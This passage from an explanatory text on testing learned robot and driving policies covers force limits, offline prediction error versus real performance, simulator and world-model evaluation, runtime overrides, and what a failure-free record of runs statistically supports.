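If the arm presses steadily against something, the force is roughly the stiffness of the spring multiplied by the distance to the target. If the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy chooses a target 20 centimetres below the tabletop, the arm presses with 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. Luo and colleagues prevent this by limiting the distance the controller uses. With a limit of 1 centimetre, the steady force is 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. Their full formula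 adds a damping term for sudden changes.

They could also have made the spring softer, but that would have made the arm less accurate. The limit is separate from the learned network, so a bad update can't remove it. *Physical AI* similarly says that learned world models can't replace low-level controllers or independent safety mechanisms. Luo and colleagues did not use the spring controller for the Jenga and pan tasks, where the policy commanded forces directly.

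The tasks also limited what could go wrong. In the memory card task, the gripper's starting position varied by only 4 centimetres in each horizontal direction. Luo and colleagues did not test the system in unstructured surroundings. The operator stayed beside the arm, and most failures, such as a fallen Jenga tower, did little harm. A motherboard is more delicate, but Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage its components, and the computer started after the robot assembled it.

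Neither team gives a full count of damaged objects or emergency stops. Amin and colleagues report how many practice episodes included corrections: 429 of 843 for espresso and 287 of 737 for varied laundry. These figures show how much human help the training required, but a correction could have followed anything from an awkward grasp to a dropped part. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations report the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents.

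Practice makes sense when a failure does little harm compared with what the robot learns from it. The espresso robot made 414 attempts without corrections. If 20% of them failed, the laboratory had to clean up or restart about 83 times, whereas 83 crashes while training a car would be unacceptable.

### Cars and heavy legged robots

The table compares the conditions that make practice tolerable for a table-mounted arm with the situation of two heavier machines.

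| Condition | Arm at a table | Car in traffic | Heavy legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low force on contact | Yes, with a suitable controller | No | Only partly, because its weight can land on something |
| Closed workspace | Yes | No | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Stopping is safe | Usually | Not in a fast lane | Not while it is balancing |
| A person has time to react | Often | Often not | Often not |
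| Cheap, replaceable objects | Usually | No | Yes in a laboratory, but the robot itself is expensive |

A car's speed and mass determine most of the force in a collision, so compliant steering would do little to reduce it. A closed test track restores some of the missing conditions, as do simulated obstacles such as the parked cars in Kelly and colleagues' tests. Neither makes it safe to practise merging in public traffic.

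The main difference between a heavy legged robot and an arm on a table is that the arm can usually hold still when someone presses the stop button, while a standing robot that loses power falls. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, two-thirds of the energy of the off-road car at full speed. An overhead frame with a harness could catch the robot, and a fence could keep people away.

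Some legged robots can learn by practicing on the real machine. Luo and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kostrikov, Smith and Levine in which a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes through real-world reinforcement learning. A light robot that falls from a low height may be able to get up and try again, but a heavy one may need repairs after each fall, so its developers have more reason to do the early practice in simulation.

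## The first run of the finished policy

A policy trained with expert-only execution first controls the machine after training ends, so there is no earlier record of how it behaves in control. Methods that let the learner act during training produce such a record. By the end of HIL-SERL's training, for example, the operator had stopped intervening, so the team had already watched the arm work alone. To get to that point, the team had to let the arm fail repeatedly.

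Even this record has gaps, because much of it describes earlier versions of the policy, which behaved differently from the final one. The off-road car's learner rarely drove for even a second at a stretch, which is little evidence of how it would drive a whole lap. With expert-only execution, though, an engineer starts with only the policy's error on recordings of the expert.

### Prediction error and driving success

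Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well this error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 policies to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator, varying the network, the training objective and the amount of data (12 minutes to 80 hours). In each test, a policy attempted 25 trips, steering while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. The main results come from a town and weather that were new to the policies.

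The team compared each policy's success rate with its steering error on recordings of the expert. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if a plot of one against the other is a straight line.

| Recordings used for the test | Error measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | Mean squared error | 0.39 |
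| Forward camera, noise added to the expert's actions | Mean squared error | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two side cameras | Mean squared error | 0.77 |
| Forward camera | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera | Share of steps with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Forward camera | Share of steps with an error that is large relative to the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |

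A correlation of 0.39 means a straight-line fit accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right and supplied off-course views like those NVIDIA used in training. Recovery examples are therefore useful for testing a policy as well as training it.

These correlations cover only the half of the policies with the lower recorded error. Leaving out the worst half usually lowers a correlation, but an engineer would choose among the better policies for a first run anyway. Codevilla and colleagues also checked, in 12 small comparisons, whether the policy with the lowest error was the best driver. It was in 6 of them when they used mean squared error, and in 10 when they used the relative measure in the last row of the table.

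In the new town, two policies had the same mean squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one policy crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips.

### Three policies with the same error

Suppose an expert drives for 2,000 steps at ten steps per second. The road is straight except for one junction, where the expert turns the front wheels 20 degrees to the left for 20 steps. Three policies make different errors on this recording:

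| Policy | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Errors added up over 20 steps, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers 2° too far left and 2° too far right in turn | 4 | 2° | 0% | 0° |
| Steers perfectly on the straights, but doesn't turn at the junction | 4 | 0.2° | 1% | 4° |
| Always steers 2° too far left | 4 | 2° | 0% | 40° |

The first policy's errors cancel out before the car has moved sideways noticeably. The second drives straight on at the junction and may hit whatever is on the far side. At 6 m/s, the third moves a typical car nearly a metre off course within two seconds unless it steers back once the drift is visible on camera, and the recording can't show whether it would.

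The second policy's mean absolute error is a tenth of the first's, even though the first policy is the harmless one. Adding up the errors over successive steps correctly ranks the first policy best. But Codevilla and colleagues found that, in CARLA, neither this method nor weighting errors by speed improved on mean absolute error. Examining junctions and other critical moments separately is therefore safer than relying on any single average.

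Tests on recordings of real driving give the same reason for caution. Codevilla and colleagues tested how well three existing networks could predict from 1,816 dashboard videos whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%. All three networks were right about 90% of the time on straight stretches, but between 32.4% and 50.7% of the time in turns. The study doesn't show which network would have driven best, because none of them drove a car in it.

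Prediction error is also a poor guide to how well a policy performs on a robot arm. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) compared six policies on real arms and found that those with lower error on held-out recordings, if anything, performed worse.

### Comparing proposals while the expert acts

Before handing over control, engineers can connect the policy to the machine's live sensors and record the actions it outputs while the expert controls the machine. This is the reverse of the forest drone's later flights, in which the policy flew and the pilot only supplied labels.

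This silent comparison takes few extra resources and adds no physical risk. It uses the real cameras and the real onboard computer, so it can reveal a badly mounted camera or a network that responds too slowly. It can also cover roads and weather missing from the training data. A disagreement is not always a mistake, since the expert may pass a parked car earlier or later than the policy would. Someone has to look at the largest disagreements, because the average may hide them.

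The comparison never shows the states that the policy's own actions would lead to, no matter how long it lasts. If the expert drives while the third policy from the example makes proposals, the log contains a steady difference of 2 degrees and the car stays in the middle of its lane. The log has no record of what the policy would propose from a metre to the left, where compounding error would begin.

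Side cameras and small disturbances to the expert's actions would cover some of these states, and both improved the correlation in CARLA. But each off-course state still yields only a single proposal. Finding out what a series of proposals leads to requires running the policy, and a simulator is the least expensive place to run it.

### Simulated trials

In a closed-loop simulation, the policy's action determines the next picture it receives, so its mistakes can build up. This test is weak if the policy trained in the same simulator, because an error such as too much tyre grip then affects both training and testing. Engineers can test in a separately built simulator, or at least vary the grip and delays beyond the training range.

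A policy that fails in simulation can be improved before it runs on the machine. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy, cloned from joystick demonstrations, that drove a simulated robot through a hospital and reached its goal in 68.7% of test runs. The team then adjusted the network offline, using a second network that predicted collisions from the distance sensors, and the success rate rose to 98.1%. Their procedure checks the safety rules on the recorded samples, so the adjusted policy can still collide in states outside those samples or when the second network fails to predict a collision.

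Several recent studies compare simulated tests with real robot arms. Some use a physics simulator, while others use a world model.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built physics simulations of six real scenes from short videos. They gave each policy 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per scene. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that the company adjusted to match its own robots. Other papers use world models. The one in *PlayWorld* (2026) learned from a robot's undirected play, and the one in *Physical Canvas* (2026) also covers touch. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to respond to a robot's movements.

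| Study | Test environment | Correlation with real performance |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Physics simulator with scanned scenes | 0.90 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *X2Real Technical Report* | Physics simulator matched to the company's robots | 0.84 |
| *PlayWorld* | World model | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | World model | 0.60, rising to 0.89 when training included data on the physical state |
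| Choromanski and colleagues | World model | 0.86, for one policy under different changes to the scene |

These correlations are much higher than the 0.39 for squared error in CARLA, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. They show that simulated tests can help choose which policy to run first, but not that the chosen policy is safe enough to run. For example, the correlation would be a perfect 1 if three policies succeeded in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but only 60%, 40% and 20% of real ones.

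The predicted success rate can be too low or too high. Choromanski and colleagues' model predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved, while both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were. The size of the error can also differ between policies. Zhou and colleagues found that one policy had a high success rate at moving a toy aubergine with the real arm but did very badly at the same task in an older physics simulator.

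The correlations are uncertain when a study compares only a few policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, which by the usual formula is compatible with a true value between about 0.85 and 0.998. The study also gave its world model a fixed sequence of the policy's actions, so the policy never reacted to the generated pictures. If those actions came from the real runs, as the description suggests, the method could not test a policy that has never run on the robot.

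In Jain and colleagues' study, the policies needed brief extra training on simulated pictures before the scores matched well. Without this training, a policy that received simulated pictures while moving the real arm performed about 25% worse. If the laboratory doesn't also put the retrained version on the robot, the policy it tested will differ slightly from the one it runs.

### Failures that a success rate hides

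For a first run, how a policy fails matters more than how it ranks against other policies. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce a policy's failures. It used pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving an object, sharply reduced the policy's success. In 95.2% of cases, the world models underestimated the drop in success. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting the stage of the task at which each policy tended to fail. The study compared the world models with a conventional simulator, so their agreement with a real robot could be better or worse.

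Physical contact is a particular weakness, although *PlayWorld* broadly matched the real pattern of failures for several policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its generated scenes were usually stable until the robot touched an object, which could then fall apart or change shape. Choromanski and colleagues saw an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another one. Their simulated runs also lasted only eight seconds, too short to show many errors that develop slowly.

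A simulation is more convincing evidence when it finds a danger than when it finds none. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and let a policy act in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. They don't report how many of the predicted dangers were real, or how many real dangers the simulator missed.

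### Low speed, tethers and overrides

The first physical run can take place at low speed. A car at 2 m/s has 1/25 of the kinetic energy it has at 10 m/s, and a supervisor has five times as long to react over the same distance.

A slow run can't reveal problems that appear only at speed. Loquercio and colleagues' drone, for example, failed only in flights faster than 5 m/s, and a car's tyres may slide only when it takes a bend fast. A slow run can also cause failures that wouldn't happen at full speed, because the policy may not have been trained on low speeds. If the expert always drove at 7 m/s, the recordings contain no examples of steering at 2 m/s.

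A tether or harness limits the damage from a fall but also changes how the machine moves. Lifting 10 metres of line at 5 grams per metre adds 12% to the weight of a 420-gram drone like the one in the forest, and the line pulls the drone to one side when it turns. A policy that flies well with the line attached may overreact without it.

A runtime override, which stops the machine when a person or program detects danger, has the same blind spots and delays as a gate used in training. It can also hide the policy's failures. If a car completes 300 runs without a collision but the override acted in 12 of them, the policy alone might have failed in up to 4% of runs. Each use of the override should count as a failure of the policy, at least until someone has examined the recording.

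These protections can be enough to test table-mounted arms without constant supervision. Zhou and colleagues kept their arms within a fixed workspace, checked the motors automatically and called an operator if the system couldn't recover. One arm completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three human interventions.

Real runs can also correct a simulator's estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) pairs real and simulated runs that start from the same positions. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs, but in 50 paired runs its real success rate is 8 percentage points lower than its simulated one. The corrected estimate is 82%. If the real and simulated results within each pair differ unpredictably, the correction is uncertain and the simulated runs add little.

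### What a clean record supports

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 14% after 20 runs (slightly below 3/20 because p is not small), 3% after 100, and 1% after 300. A policy that fails more than 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

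The runs have to be independent, but three hundred runs on one afternoon share the same light, the same floor and the same motors. Zhou and colleagues repeated a test of 50 runs nine times with the same policy. The success rate stayed steady for the first seven tests, or 350 runs, and then fell after about eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a policy always fails at one type of junction, which appears in 1% of test journeys. The policy has about a 5% chance of completing 300 journeys without a failure. If the car moves to a district where 20% of journeys include such a junction, it will fail on those 20%. For the same reason, 300 clean runs at 2 m/s don't support a 1% bound at 7 m/s, and 300 clean simulated runs support that bound only in the simulator.

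Retraining restarts the count of runs without a failure, because the new policy may fail where the old one succeeded. On-policy training has the same problem, since most of its runs come from earlier versions of the policy. Repeated retraining also makes a clean record weaker evidence. If a laboratory keeps retraining without real improvement and the failure rate stays at 1%, each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Over ten versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

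An arm as fast as Zhou and colleagues' could complete 300 runs in about eight and a half hours. A car needs far more evidence because its failures are much worse. To support a bound of one crash per million kilometres, it would have to drive 3 million kilometres without crashing. At 50 km/h, that would take 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of driving day and night.
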